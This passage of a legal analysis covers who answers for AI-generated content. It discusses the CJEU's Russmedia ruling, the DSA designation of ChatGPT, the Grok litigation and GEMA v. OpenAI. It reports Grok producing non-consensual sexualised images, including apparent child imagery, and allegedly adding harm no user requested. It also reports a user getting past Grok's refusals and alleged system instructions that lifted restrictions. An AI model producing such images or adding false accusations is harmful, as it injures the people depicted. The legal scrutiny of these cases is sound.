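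Anna's request for a forceful review falls somewhere between the last two prompts. She supplies an accusation that she wrongly believes and invites the model to strengthen it, but she does not ask it to invent a criminal conviction. If the model adds one and she posts it, she has spread a false statement that she could have checked. The provider could argue that the warning under its text box gave her reason to check, but people who read the review on the website won't have seen that warning.

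## Russmedia: when a European host answers for what users post

The Munich court refused Google the hosting exemption in May 2026 because it treated the AI-written summaries as Google's own content. Most European cases on the exemption concern material that users supplied. Since 2010 the EU's Court of Justice, whose interpretations of EU law bind national courts, has been deciding how much a service can do with such material and still count as a host. In December 2025, in a case against the Romanian company Russmedia, it held that a host cannot use the exemption against a claim that it broke data protection law.

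### Which acts cost a service its exemption

The exemption began as Article 14 of the e-Commerce Directive of 2000, and the Digital Services Act later kept it largely unchanged. The first major case, *Google France* (2010), concerned AdWords, which let advertisers pay for their links to appear when people searched for a chosen keyword. Some advertisers had chosen other companies' trade marks, including Louis Vuitton's. CMS Law-Now's *Trade mark infringement and intermediary liability* (2010) explains that Google did not lose the exemption merely by charging for the service or matching keywords to searches, but could lose it by helping to write the advertisement or choose the keywords. According to 5RB's *Google France, Google Inc. v Louis Vuitton Malletier*, the essential question was whether Google had played an active role that gave it knowledge of, or control over, the stored data. The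 Court left that question to the national court.

In *L'Oréal v. eBay* (2011), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a marketplace where sellers offered goods that infringed L'Oréal's trade marks. eBay could store the offers, set its terms, take a percentage of each sale and give customers general information without losing the hosting exemption from liability. But if it helped a seller by promoting an offer or optimising its presentation, it was no longer neutral between the seller and buyers and lost the exemption for that offer. The Court left the national court to decide whether eBay had given such help.

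A neutral host can still lose protection because of what it learns. For damages claims, the judges considered whether a diligent business would have recognised the illegality from the facts the host had. Those facts might come from a complaint or the host's own investigation, though a complaint can be too vague to count.

*YouTube and Cyando* (2021) concerned copyrighted works users had uploaded to a video site and a file-hosting service. Burness Paull's *YouTube and Cyando* reports that a platform did not necessarily have specific knowledge of an infringing video just because its software had indexed and recommended it. A platform also did not lose its exemption from liability by using technology to detect infringements. A company that filters content as a safeguard therefore does not become responsible for everything its filter has scanned.

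eBay's promotion counts against it while YouTube's recommendations do not, probably because eBay was helping particular sellers with particular offers, whereas YouTube's software treated all uploads alike. An American judge drew a similar distinction in *Suddeth v. Meta*, where Meta kept its protection even though its algorithms had directed fraudulent advertisements to users.

The European and American tests differ more over editing. Under *Roommates.com*, an editor who corrects a libellous message keeps protection, because the corrections are not what made it libellous. But a host can lose protection under *L'Oréal* by improving the presentation of a user's content, even if the improvement is harmless. A provider whose model only tidied Anna's review of her builder, Peter Holt, might therefore be safer in California than in Europe.

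### A false advertisement, removed within an hour

On 1 August 2018 an unidentified person placed an advertisement on Russmedia's online marketplace, publi24.ro, that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services. It included her photographs and telephone number without her consent. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her request, but other websites had already copied it. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Data protection* (2025), a court in Cluj-Napoca awarded her €7,000, but a second court reversed the award because Russmedia was merely a host. She appealed, and a third court asked the Court of Justice for guidance.

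Under the hosting exemption alone, Russmedia had a good defence, because it had not known about the advertisement and acted quickly once it did. The Romanian judges wondered whether a host should need a complaint before it must act against something so obviously unlawful. The Court of Justice began instead with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on the use of information about people. It did not answer the judges' question directly or decide whether Russmedia had played an active role.

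### Controllers and joint controllers

The GDPR places most of its duties on the "controller", the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data (the "purposes and means" of processing). Processing covers almost anything done with information about an identifiable person, including putting it on a web page. Two parties that determine the purposes and means together are joint controllers. They can do so through separate decisions that complement each other, and they need not carry equal responsibility.

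In *Fashion ID* (2019), the Court treated an online clothes shop as a joint controller with Facebook because the shop had put Facebook's "Like" button on its site. The button sent visitors' data to Facebook, and the shop shared responsibility for that transfer even though it had no access to the data.

In *X mod Russmedia Digital SRL, Inform Media Press SRL* (2025, Danish version), the Court of Justice of the European Union reasoned that the anonymous advertiser was the main person who determined why and how the woman's data appeared online. But the advertisement reached the public only through Russmedia's site, and Russmedia published advertisements for its own commercial purposes. Its terms let it copy, modify and translate them, pass them to partners, or delete them without giving a valid reason. Russmedia shared the advertiser's aim of making the advertisement public, from which it hoped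 to profit, though not the advertiser's wish to hurt the woman.

Russmedia also helped determine the means of processing, because it provided the site. The Court said that a marketplace does this when it sets an advertisement's presentation, duration or audience, or the headings under which it appears. Taylor Wessing (2025) reads any one of these as enough. Woods (2025), in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*, agrees that the Court seems to list them as alternatives but finds it still unclear how many a claimant needs. Korpisaari (2026), in *The CJEU's Russmedia Judgment*, suggests that a platform with more modest terms of use might not be a controller.

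The judges said Russmedia could not escape a controller's responsibility just because it had not written the advertisement. Data protection law exists to protect the person the data describe, and publication exposes her to the same harm whoever wrote the words. American courts, and courts applying the active role test, consider what the service did to the content. Under data protection law, by contrast, a controller is responsible for its decision to process the data, so its responsibility can begin before it knows what a particular advertisement contains.

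### What Russmedia should have done before publication

The GDPR gives extra protection to certain sensitive data, including information about a person's health, religion, political opinions or sex life. The judges held that a false statement about someone's sex life still counts as sensitive data. A marketplace that knows, or should know, that users may post such data in advertisements must design its service to find those advertisements before publishing them. It must then check whether the advertiser is the person described. If not, it must refuse the advertisement unless the advertiser can show that this person has given explicit consent, or another GDPR exception applies.

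A marketplace must also use suitable technical measures to stop other sites from copying these advertisements. If copying still happens, the marketplace is not automatically at fault and may prove that its precautions were adequate. But the judges traced the woman's loss of control over her data to the first unlawful publication, which weakens any argument that the copying sites alone caused the lasting harm. Korpisaari notes that the judges did not explain when a later copy breaks the chain of causation in a claim for damages.

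Russmedia could not use the hosting exemption to avoid these duties, because the e-Commerce Directive does not apply to matters that data protection law governs. One sentence in the GDPR seems to preserve the exemption, since it leaves the Directive's rules on hosts unaffected. The judges read this to mean that a company with GDPR duties can still claim the exemption in other disputes. An ordinary defamation claim would be one example.

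The Digital Services Act has since replaced the Directive's rules on hosts. Korpisaari expects the same result under the new law, which states that it does not affect the GDPR. Woods is less certain, because the Act lacks the Directive's clear exclusion of data protection. British courts may consider *Russmedia* but do not have to follow it. Woods adds that *CG v. Facebook*, an older case from Northern Ireland, suggests the exemption could apply to data protection claims there.

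### Does the judgment undermine hosting protection?

Many lawyers think the judgment does serious damage. WSGR Data Advisor's *CJEU Rules on Online Marketplaces’ Liability for User Content Under the GDPR* (2025) says it departs from long-standing case law and introduces strict monitoring before publication. Verfassungsblog's *Judicial De-Simplification* (2025) warns that platforms can no longer rely confidently on the exemption when users' posts break data protection law, although a narrow reading would limit the damage. Cisse and O’Connell (2026), in *EU*, a post for the law firm Linklaters, see little in the reasoning that would confine the judgment to advertisements.

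EU law forbids governments to make hosts monitor everything their users post, yet a site can hardly find the sensitive advertisements without scanning all of them. The judges said that complying with the GDPR does not amount to general monitoring but, as Woods points out, did not explain why. Korpisaari adds that the ruling, though meant to protect privacy, gives platforms a reason to collect more identity documents and to block lawful posts from people who need anonymity, such as someone seeking advice about an illness.

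The judgment's defenders reply that the Court applied existing law. Greenberg Traurig's *CJEU’s Russmedia Decision Expands Platform Controller Duties Under GDPR* says the judgment introduces no fundamentally new principles, because the Court had long defined controllers broadly and kept data protection separate from the rules on hosts. Woods says the judgment builds on cases such as *Fashion ID* and leaves a host's immunity for unlawful content intact. Korpisaari thinks the strict duties depended on the unusual facts, including the sensitive data, the obvious harm and an advertiser the victim could not identify.

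The defenders are right about the legal structure, but that may not help a host much. Most damaging posts about a named person contain personal data, so a victim who would lose a defamation claim because of the exemption can often bring a data protection claim instead. Holt could try this against the website that published Anna's review.

Holt would not get all the protection the Romanian woman got, because an accusation of fraud is not on the GDPR's list of sensitive data. Criminal convictions have a separate, restrictive rule, but the court did not base Russmedia's duties on it. But every controller must take reasonable steps to correct or erase inaccurate data, and Holt could rely on that duty without showing that the website should have checked the review in advance.

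### Is a chatbot a host?

The Digital Services Act protects a host that stores "information provided by a recipient of the service", which for a chatbot means information from the user. Whether a chatbot provider is protected therefore depends on which part of the conversation a claim concerns.

Anna's prompt fits these words because she wrote it and the provider stores it on its servers. If Holt sued over that storage alone, the provider could claim the exemption, at least until it learned enough to recognise the accusation as unlawful.

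A stored conversation also contains the model's replies. The provider has only a weak argument that Anna supplied those too by asking for them and keeping the chat, because saving a text does not make her its author. If she copies the review to another website, however, she does provide it to that website. The website can then be a host of that text, even though the AI provider has no hosting exemption for it.

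The output itself is the hardest part to fit within the Act. Eurasia Review's *EU Court Ruling Clarifies Online Platforms' Responsibility For Copyright Infringements* quotes the copyright scholar Eleonora Rosati, who concludes from *YouTube and Cyando* that the exemption can cover only other people's illegal activities, not the platform's "own acts". Composing a sentence looks like an act of the company that runs the model, though Rosati was not writing about chatbots. A provider has a better argument where the model repeats Anna's accusation word for word, because the information came from her. If the model makes the accusation more persuasive, the provider is giving the kind of help that would make a marketplace lose its exemption under *L'Oréal*.

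The Court's press release on the YouTube case describes a neutral service as "merely technical, automatic and passive". A provider could argue that its model works automatically, as YouTube's recommendation software does, but a system that writes new accusations is hard to describe as passive. Similar disputes arise over images, as in an Amsterdam order against Grok, and over copyright, as in the German case *GEMA v. OpenAI*.

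Korpisaari doubts that it still makes sense to class even ordinary platforms as either passive hosts or full publishers, because they shape what people see without writing it. This criticism has some force for chatbots, which mix a user's words with their own. But it does not help chatbot providers, because Korpisaari would assign responsibility according to a company's actual influence, and a chatbot provider has more influence over a reply than a marketplace has over an advertisement.

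### The Commission's decision on ChatGPT

The European Commission, which supervises the largest services under the Digital Services Act, has avoided most of these difficulties by treating ChatGPT as a search engine. It had earlier said that the Act could cover large AI models built into services it had already designated, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform*. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT itself as a "very large online search engine" on 31 August 2026. That day it also classified Reddit and Roblox as online platforms, because their users spread content through them, according to Euronext.

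The designation requires OpenAI to assess and reduce risks such as the spread of illegal content, and to submit to audits. It does not determine who must compensate someone like Holt, or whether a reply counts as the user's information. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users in the EU are only some of its users there, and that not every chat searches the web. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and its decision does not appear to separate search from chat. Vermeulen and Lemoine think OpenAI may have to assess the chat function's risks too, because the Act covers systems related to a designated service.

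### Applying Russmedia to a chatbot

*Russmedia* may make the hosting question less important for false statements about people. Even if a provider persuaded a court that it was only a host, Holt could argue that it was a controller of his personal data. The provider chooses the model, decides how long to keep conversations and runs the service for profit, so it seems at least as involved in deciding the purposes and means of processing the data as Russmedia was. Anna might be a joint controller once she posts the review. While she is only chatting, the GDPR's exemption for purely personal activities may cover her, but it would not cover the company.

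The duty to check in advance is harder to apply to chatbot providers. The judges tied it to the risk of publishing sensitive data to the whole internet, and a private reply to Anna carries less of that risk than an answer that Grok posts on X. Checking Anna's identity would also achieve little, because it would not show whether Holt was a fraud. But a claim that Holt is an alcoholic is sensitive because it concerns his health. By the reasoning in *Russmedia*, the provider of a chatbot that answers in public should have a system that can catch such a claim before the chatbot posts it.

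## Grok's altered photographs: a user's request carried out by the model

In the winter of 2025–26, users of xAI's chatbot Grok asked it for sexualised versions of photographs of real people, and it produced them. Users rarely ask a chatbot for the false statements that lead to libel suits. Frederick Riehl, for example, only wanted a summary of a document, so xAI has a better case for blaming its users than OpenAI had for blaming him. But the model still made the picture from the user's typed sentence, often using a photograph that a third person had posted.

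### Eleven days on X

Grok is available through its own app and website and inside the social network X, which has the same owner as xAI. Around 29 December 2025, Elon Musk announced that people could use Grok to edit pictures already posted on X. The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) describes a button that took a user from any picture on X to Grok, and another that shared the edited version on X.

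Users could also write to Grok's account in a public reply. Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, who founded the website MuslimGirl, alleges that several accounts did this under a photograph of her and that Grok's account posted the altered images, according to Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). If she is right, the company's own account published the images its model made.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) quotes testimony that about 65 percent of the images were sexualised, or 190 sexualised images a minute. That share implies that Grok produced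 roughly 4.6 million images in total.

The estimate is better evidence of scale than of how many people Grok's users harmed. The figure for children, 23,338, is also an estimate from the same sample, and the researchers had to judge age by appearance. They did not establish how many images showed real people or how many of those people had consented. The estimate covers only images that appeared on X, so it leaves out those that users made in the app and kept to themselves.

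X restricted the feature in stages. Around 9 January it limited image generation to paying users, and on 14 January it announced technical measures to stop Grok's account from putting real people into revealing clothing. Two days later the Guardian reported that Grok could still turn photographs of fully clothed women into videos of them undressing to bikinis and post the results on X. xAI says it had further safeguards in place worldwide by 20 January. Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok, according to The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. On 26 January the European Commission opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act.

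### The Amsterdam order

Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online sexual abuse, thought the restrictions were not working. It demanded changes on 4 February and then sued xAI, X Corp. and the Irish company that runs X in Europe. The companies told the judge that they too wanted to prevent sexual images of children and images altered to undress people without their consent, so the dispute was over whether they had done enough.

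Offlimits needed two legal grounds. It relied on the GDPR for images of real people, because an altered photograph of an identifiable person uses that person's data, and xAI's privacy policy named xAI as the controller. It relied on the Dutch law of civil wrongs for child abuse images, because these may show children who do not exist and so have no data to protect.

The evidence about the safeguards came mainly from tests that Offlimits ran on 9 March, three days before the hearing. Offlimits used a photograph of a real man to generate a sexualised video, and Grok did not check whether he had consented. Three days before the tests, the companies' lawyers had written that they "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok permitted such images. Offlimits also produced images of a fictional girl whom it described as about 14. The judge found one of them clearly sexualised but did not decide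 its legal status, because nobody could establish a fictional person's age.

The companies had repeated the prompts and reported that Grok refused them on X. The judge did not think this removed the doubt. The safeguards they described seemed not to cover Grok's separate app, and the companies had also told the court that nobody could guarantee complete compliance. They had never tested prompts that gave a child's age, because making the resulting images would be illegal. Even a careful provider may be unable to test a safeguard without risking the offence it is meant to prevent. But without those tests, the companies had little basis for saying that Grok could not produce the images.

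xAI's main argument on responsibility was that the user generates the image and "uses Grok as a tool". On 26 March 2026 the judge answered that this did not matter for the orders Offlimits wanted. xAI controlled what Grok could do, so it was "the appropriate party to prevent the generation and dissemination of unlawful images". That was enough whether or not xAI was itself liable alongside its users.

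The Amsterdam judge restrained xAI although he or she called it an "internet intermediary", a term that usually describes a company carrying other people's material. Golunova (2026), in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*, reads the ruling as requiring xAI and X to prevent unlawful outputs even though other people write the prompts. The Munich court, by contrast, restrained Google because it considered the AI summaries to be Google's own content.

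The judge also touched on blame, calling it plausible that the companies were "unlawfully and culpably" contributing to a climate of online abuse. A later court could build on that remark to find them liable. But it was a provisional view in urgent proceedings, and the answer to the tool argument does not depend on it.

### Why an injunction is easier to get than damages

An injunction orders someone to do something or to stop. Damages compensate a particular person for a loss, so a court normally has to find that the defendant committed a wrong and caused that loss. If a user was also to blame, the court may have to work out each party's share. Offlimits did not ask for damages and did not have to name any victims.

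The Amsterdam judge needed to find only that unlawful images were likely to continue and that xAI could prevent them. xAI's ability to prevent the images is a good reason to restrain xAI, because an order against one user would leave every other user free to continue. It is a weaker reason to make xAI pay for images that already exist, because a party may be able to stop a harm without having caused it. Similarly, under Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, a court may order a host to end an infringement even when the host is exempt from liability.

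The order forbids xAI to generate or distribute sexual images that undress people living in the Netherlands without their express consent. It also forbids xAI to produce or distribute child abuse images there. The two companies behind X may not offer Grok on the platform while xAI is in breach, although the order against the American company, X Corp., covers only images of Dutch residents. Each company must pay €100,000 for every day it disobeys, up to €10 million each, to the foundation Offlimits rather than to the people in the pictures.

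As worded, the order forbids a result and makes no exception for a company that took reasonable care, so one image could in principle start the daily penalties. By contrast, Germany's Federal Court of Justice required Google only to take reasonable steps in a case about autocomplete. The companies said such images were already impossible, and the Amsterdam judge thought they had little to complain about, because if that were true they would pay nothing. The order took effect immediately, so an appeal would not suspend it.

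### When the model adds what no user requested

A lawsuit by Jess Asato, a Labour member of the British Parliament, raises the question that the Amsterdam judge left open. On 6 January she wrote publicly that using AI to undress women was a form of sexual assault. About five days later, users began asking Grok for images of her. JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* reports that she sued xAI in the High Court in London in June for breach of data protection law and misuse of private information.

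One output was a video, made from a television interview, that depicted men assaulting Asato. She alleges that it contained elements no user had requested. If she can prove this, xAI cannot attribute those parts to the user's instructions. They would resemble the false fraud conviction that a chatbot might add to Anna's review of her builder, Peter Holt.

The comparison is not exact, because a user who asks for a degrading video in a dozen words leaves the model to choose almost every detail, including most of the movements. xAI could argue that the additions only carried out what the user wanted, just as a forceful review carries out Anna's request for one. Asato's better answer may be that some additions, such as a further act of violence, make the wrong worse by adding a new injury, while others, such as a changed background, add little.

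Asato also relies on hidden instructions in which, her lawyers allege, xAI told Grok that it had "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content" and should "assume good intent". They also allege that xAI had weakened earlier filters and, around 9 January, moved a "spicy mode" behind a paid subscription. If the instructions were as she describes, xAI had made a general decision to accept requests that other companies' models would refuse, and had made it before any user typed her name. This part of the case therefore does not depend on who designed any particular image.

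She wants damages and an order requiring xAI to delete every copy of the images, stop Grok from generating images of her and stop training on her data. xAI had not filed a defence by late July. She also cites a British offence of creating an intimate image without consent, in force since February 2026. The images date from January, so the offence may help her more in preventing new ones than in getting compensation for the existing ones.

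Altered pictures differ from text even when the model adds nothing unexpected, as a less serious example shows. Suppose Anna uploads a photograph from Holt's website and asks for a version that shows him in handcuffs. The false suggestion that police have arrested him is hers, but the model produces a picture that looks like evidence for it. A model that only repeated her written accusation would add no such support. An image model therefore contributes substantially even when it does exactly what the user asked, and a court will miss that contribution if it looks only for content the user didn't request.

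### The American suits

Under the material contribution test, American courts would have to consider what makes a sexualised photograph unlawful. The wrong is attaching sexual content to a real person without consent. The user chooses the person and asks for the content, and the model makes it. In *Bouck v. Meta*, Judge Seeborg treated AI-written advertising text as Meta's creation even though scammers had inspired it, and his reasoning fits altered photographs well. A feature sold as a "spicy mode" could also count as encouragement under the Tenth Circuit's *Accusearch* test, at least for images of adults.

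Ashley St. Clair, an influencer and the mother of one of Musk's children, brought an early suit in January 2026, alleging that Grok created intimate images of her without her consent. Much of the dispute has been over where she may sue. According to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026), xAI sued her in a federal court in Texas, alleging that she had broken its terms of service by suing in New York. In April she asked the Texas judge to dismiss xAI's case, calling it "jurisdictional bullying".

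KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, describes a similar dispute over a suit in San Jose. Since November 2024, X's terms have directed users to sue in northern Texas. One plaintiff says Grok posted at least six altered images of her within two days after she posted a photograph. Another plaintiff is not alleged to use X. xAI would find it hard to hold that person, or anyone whose photograph a stranger uploads, to terms that only users accept.

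Other plaintiffs focus on safeguards. Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026) reports a class action filed in California on 23 January, which alleges that xAI knew of the danger to women and girls and chose to profit from demand for the images. Minnesota's court papers list a class action by five children in California and suits by two families in Arkansas. In November, Hutchinson's *Elon Musk's Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification* (2026) described claims by several people that Grok was directly responsible for naked images based on photographs taken of them as children. The Minnesota papers also cite a report that SpaceX, xAI's parent company, has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses in these and other cases.

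Al-Khatahtbeh sued on 18 November. She says the images removed her hijab as well as her clothes, and that the removal targeted her religion. It could matter whether the users' requests mentioned the hijab or the model removed it unprompted. Her case may be easier to prove than one about a private chat, because users wrote their requests as public comments and a court can compare them with the resulting images. She also alleges that after she reported the images, X hid some from her but left them visible to everyone else. That allegation concerns X's own conduct, so it would stand even if a court found that users had created all the images.

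Virginia and Oregon avoid the question of authorship in suits they filed on 23 November. Both allege that Musk's AI companies misled consumers about Grok's safeguards, and Oregon also alleges that offering the tool with inadequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). Consumer law allows penalties of up to $2,500 for each wilful violation in Virginia and $25,000 in Oregon. Baltimore had sued under consumer protection law in March.

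The advantage of the states' approach is that a company cannot blame users for promises it made about its own product. The disadvantage is that these claims punish misleading assurances rather than the making of the image, so a company that promised nothing might escape them, although Oregon's second claim is broader. X's safety team responded that its rules forbid such images and that users had deliberately bypassed the safeguards.

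### Suing the user

xAI put the same argument into a lawsuit of its own. In July 2026 it sued Terry Harwood, a man from South Carolina, in federal court in Texas. It alleges that he used Grok to turn ordinary photographs into sexual images, including child abuse material, without the knowledge of the people in them. He faces separate criminal charges in South Carolina and had not publicly responded to the civil suit when The Next Web wrote about it. Maruf, reporting for CNN, calls it one of the first suits by a technology company against a user over explicit AI content.

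xAI is suing Harwood for breach of its terms of service, and wants damages and a permanent ban on his use of the platform. The company describes Grok as a "neutral tool, subject to user control", according to Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok*, and says its safeguards blocked his requests until he found a way past them. Its complaint opens with a post in which Musk promised that people who make illegal content with Grok would face "the same consequences as if they upload illegal content".

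Musk's comparison assumes that xAI's role is like that of a website hosting an upload, which is the point in dispute. Someone who uploads a picture supplies the finished file, and the website only displays it. By xAI's own account, Harwood supplied instructions and non-sexual photographs, and Grok produced the sexual content. Harwood may well deserve the same punishment as an uploader, but that does not mean xAI should have the same protection as a website that receives an upload.

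A user who deliberately gets past a model's refusal is more to blame than one who gets the image on the first request, because he knows the company does not want it made. In a negligence case, the safeguards he had to get past could also help show that the company took reasonable care. A court might even treat a sufficiently determined user as the only legal cause of the harm.

The strength of the argument depends on how hard the safeguards were to defeat. If a user could get past them in a few minutes, they do not prove much care. xAI also says that in 2026 it has suspended more than 52,000 accounts and sent more than 73,000 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, leading to nearly 250 arrests. These figures show that the company detects and acts on a great deal of abuse, but also that it knows abuse is common, so it cannot easily describe someone like Harwood as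 unforeseeable. They do not measure how many abusive requests succeeded undetected.

If Asato's description of the hidden instructions is accurate, many users in early January did not have to get around any safeguards. xAI cannot defend an image made on 5 January by citing a safeguard it introduced on 14 or 20 January. It has a stronger case for later images, but a court would need the record of each conversation to know whether the model refused first.

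A win for xAI against Harwood would not settle any victim's claim, because the people in the photographs never agreed to the contract between him and xAI. A judge could find that Harwood broke the contract without considering whether xAI should have built stronger safeguards. Both could be at fault, and whether a company can recover its losses from a user like him is a separate question.

### Minnesota makes the provider responsible

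Minnesota's legislature made the provider responsible in a law that passed with only one vote against and came into force on 1 August 2026. Three women had testified at a committee hearing that a man they knew and trusted had used AI to make sexual images of them and of dozens of other women. Legislators also heard testimony that more than half of victims do not know who made the images, which leaves them with no user to sue.

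The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* prohibits anyone who "owns or controls" a website, app or other service from letting a user "nudify" an image or doing it for them. Nudifying an image of an identifiable individual means showing an intimate body part that the original did not, so realistically that a reasonable person would believe it belonged to that individual. A victim can recover up to three times the actual damages, plus punitive damages and legal fees. The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful use.

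The law does not require proof that the company knew about the image or was careless. A company that allowed the use is liable however good its safeguards were, so a defence like the one xAI outlined against Harwood would not fit the law's wording. A court might read "allow" to exclude uses that the company tried to block, but the law has no express provision on safeguards.

The ban exempts services that require the user's own "technical skill", meaning substantial individual skill and judgment to control the output, so it does not cover editing software such as Photoshop. The exemption works as a rule about authorship, in which the law treats the picture as more the user's own the more skilled work the user must do, and a typed request counts for little. No American court has had such a clear rule for text, where Anna's carefully written accusation and a one-line request can both produce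 the same review.

xAI sued on 27 July, days before the law took effect, and asked for an emergency order two days later. In its US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), Judge Donovan Frank refused on 31 July because the company had waited almost three months since the governor signed the law. He refused a longer-lasting preliminary injunction on 4 September. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) quotes his view that the balance of harms tipped "steeply in favor of the State". He did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment, as MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) notes.

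xAI appealed that day. On 2 October the federal appeal court for the region, the Eighth Circuit, stopped Minnesota from enforcing the law while the appeal continues, as Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring ‘nudified’ photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). It is therefore impossible to tell whether the judges doubted the law itself or disagreed with Frank about the urgency.

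Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*, reports that xAI disabled nudification for users in the state in response to the law, and that its blocking of image-editing requests there rose by more than 10 percent. This could hurt xAI in the damages suits, because a plaintiff can point to a precaution that the company was able to take within weeks. xAI can answer that some of the extra blocked requests may have been harmless. That is a real drawback, but its size depends on what users were asking for, which the percentage does not show.

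### Is Grok a tool or a speaker?

xAI argues that the law restricts speech because of its content and reaches too much of it. One of its examples is a satirical picture of a male politician as a shirtless strongman. It points out that the law has no exception for art, journalism or medicine, and none for adults who agree to the alteration. It also objects to strict liability for companies whose rules already forbid nudification and who enforce those rules. In its view the state could rely on existing laws against distributing such images, including the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act.

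Minnesota replies that it regulates a tool, not what anyone says with it. The state argues that users may have a right of free speech in the pictures, but xAI does not. It adds that xAI cannot speak for those users, because the company forbids them to make the images and has sued one of them. The state compares relying on existing laws against distribution to setting out buckets in a flooding room without fixing the leak. It says the harm occurs when the software makes the image, even if only the person who requested it sees it.

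The state has strong reasons for acting at the source. A victim cannot ask a website to remove a picture she does not know about, and a criminal law does little against someone nobody can identify. The state's answer on satire is less convincing. The Attorney General's Office says the law fully exempts parody because it covers only realistic images, but it also says an image of the shirtless politician is acceptable if someone makes it without an automatic tool. This suggests that a realistic version made with Grok may be illegal.

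Another weak point of Minnesota's law is that it does not mention consent. The Amsterdam order forbids undressing people who have not agreed, and the EU has since agreed a ban on non-consensual intimate deepfakes, according to The Next Web. Minnesota says that a consenting adult can simply take a nude photograph. That is true, but by saying so the state concedes that its ban covers some images that harm nobody. It must defend the ban by arguing that a model cannot reliably check whether the person in a photograph has agreed, and the Offlimits tests suggest that Grok did not try to check.

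Both sides have also taken positions that could cause them trouble elsewhere. xAI calls Grok a neutral tool when someone tries to hold the company liable, but claims constitutional protection for the pictures Grok produces. These positions don't strictly contradict each other, because xAI says the speech belongs to its users. But Minnesota can fairly ask why a company that only supplies a tool should defend speech the state has banned.

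Minnesota takes a larger risk by arguing that Grok is not speech because it only helps users generate content. The state cites *Dyroff*, a Ninth Circuit case that a website won under Section 230, which Minnesota's law expressly leaves intact. If a court accepts that the pictures are entirely the users' content, xAI can quote the state's brief to claim protection from liability for them. Minnesota would do better to argue that the model creates the image at the user's request, but it would then have to explain why creating an image is not expression.

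## GEMA v. OpenAI: who makes the copy when a prompt draws it out

OpenAI has argued that users produce the song lyrics its models output, much as xAI argues about Grok's pictures. The argument matters in copyright law because a court often has to decide who made a copy before it can decide who infringed. On 11 November 2025, Munich Regional Court I, which later ruled against Google over its AI summaries, held that OpenAI, not its users, had copied the lyrics of nine German songs.

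### Nine songs and some simple questions

GEMA, the claimant, collects royalties for composers, lyricists and music publishers in Germany. Its lawyers asked ChatGPT for the words of nine well-known songs, including "Atemlos" by Kristina Bach and "Männer" by Herbert Grönemeyer. According to the full judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), they asked what the lyrics of a song were, who had written them, and how the chorus or a verse went. ChatGPT, which had the lyrics in its training data, answered without searching the web.

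Some of the answers mixed real lyrics with invented ones, but the real lines were still recognisable. For "36 Grad", ChatGPT gave the chorus word for word and then made up the first verse. For "Männer", it got four lines right. They total only fifteen words in German, but the judges considered them original enough for copyright protection.

The court found infringement at two stages. The first was training, before anyone typed a prompt. The judges decided that training had fixed these lyrics in the models' parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, because a simple prompt could reproduce them. They called this memorisation and treated it as copying. They rejected OpenAI's argument that its models learn patterns from the whole of their training data and store no particular text (Taylor Wessing, *Regional Court of Munich I*, 2025). The second stage was output, when ChatGPT copied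 the lyrics onto users' devices and into the chat history on OpenAI's servers, and made them available to the public.

OpenAI argued that the user alone makes the copy in the second stage, because the prompt largely determines the output and starts an automatic process. It added that a provider cannot know what a model will generate until it does.

The judges applied a concept from criminal law, *Tatherrschaft*, or control over the act, which helps German courts distinguish a principal offender from someone who merely assists. They found that OpenAI had this control because it had trained its models on the lyrics, designed the models and was responsible for the memorisation. The prompts were simple and specified none of the content, so the user did not become the copier merely by triggering the copying.

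OpenAI's best comparison was with online radio recorders, whose customers Germany's Federal Court of Justice treats as the makers of the recordings. The Munich judges replied that OpenAI's models are not recording devices. This seems right, because a recorder captures a broadcast from elsewhere, while ChatGPT already contained the lyrics when GEMA's lawyers asked for them.

The court ordered OpenAI to stop, to disclose how much it had used the lyrics and what it had earned from them, and to compensate GEMA. It rejected GEMA's claim that ChatGPT had violated the lyricists' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*).

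OpenAI's appeal is before the Higher Regional Court in Munich, where Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists it as pending.

### When does a user provoke the copy?

The judges left open one exception to providers' responsibility. They said control might pass to the user if the user provokes the output. They did not define provocation, because they thought GEMA's prompts were too simple to raise the question.

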